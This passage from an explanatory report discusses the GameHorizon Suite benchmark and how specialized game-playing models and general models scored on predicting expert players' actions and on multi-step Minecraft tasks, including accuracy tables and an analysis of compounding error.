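An outside test gave much less flattering results. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GameHorizon Suite*, recorded 5,000 hours of play by 100 experts in 21 games, most of them big-budget titles, and used the recordings to test 47 AI models. In the task that they gave to specialized game-playing models, the model receives a few frames and a short instruction, and the correct answer is the sequence of actions that the player took. These models can't answer questions, so the researchers compared the actions they produced with four possible answers and counted the closest match as the model's choice:

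| Model | Big-budget games | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels2Play | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| NitroGen | 22.0% | not reported |
| JARVIS-VLA, further trained on Minecraft | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, a general model | 53.8% | 54.1% |

Guessing would get 25%, so Pixels2Play did no better than chance. Its training data includes Minecraft and Grand Theft Auto V, one of the larger games in the test, so Wang and colleagues' description of the games as unseen isn't quite right. Training on those games evidently didn't help much.

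Pixels2Play may still be able to play these games despite this result. A good player may choose a different sequence from the recorded one, and the scoring counts an output that resembles none of the four options as wrong. The general model also has an advantage, because it can read the options and use the instruction to rule some out. In a related test of four general models, adding a short instruction to the frames raised their average accuracy from 44.5% to 58.6%. Still, a policy that had learned to choose suitable actions from what is on the screen in any 3D game should have done better than chance.

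The specialized models were not tested on the longer tasks. In 2025, Yue and colleagues wrote that an earlier version of Pixels2Play played simple games at the level of a novice but struggled to complete levels that required longer planning. GameHorizon shows how hard such tasks are for much more capable general models. Wang and colleagues gave 12 of these models 20 tasks in Minecraft, with 62 steps in all, such as collecting milk, baking a cake and putting it on a table. When a model failed a step, they reset the game as if the step had succeeded so that the model could attempt the rest, but they counted the whole task as failed.

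The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 66% of the steps but only 45% of the tasks. Kimi K3 completed 47% of the steps and 10% of the tasks. With about three steps per task, if failures were independent, GPT-6 Astra would have completed roughly 28% of the tasks and Kimi K3 roughly 10%. Kimi K3 matched that estimate, while GPT-6 Astra exceeded it because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. This is a mild form of compounding error, since the resets meant the models didn't have to recover from their own mistakes.

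Giving the general models the player's longer-term goals also helped them predict what the player would do next. With frames alone, four of them chose the right future actions 34.6% of the time. Adding a short instruction about the current action raised this only to 34.8%, but adding the player's goals for the next few minutes raised it to 41.8%. As with the buttons in the maze, a player's next action depends partly on a plan that the last few frames don't show.
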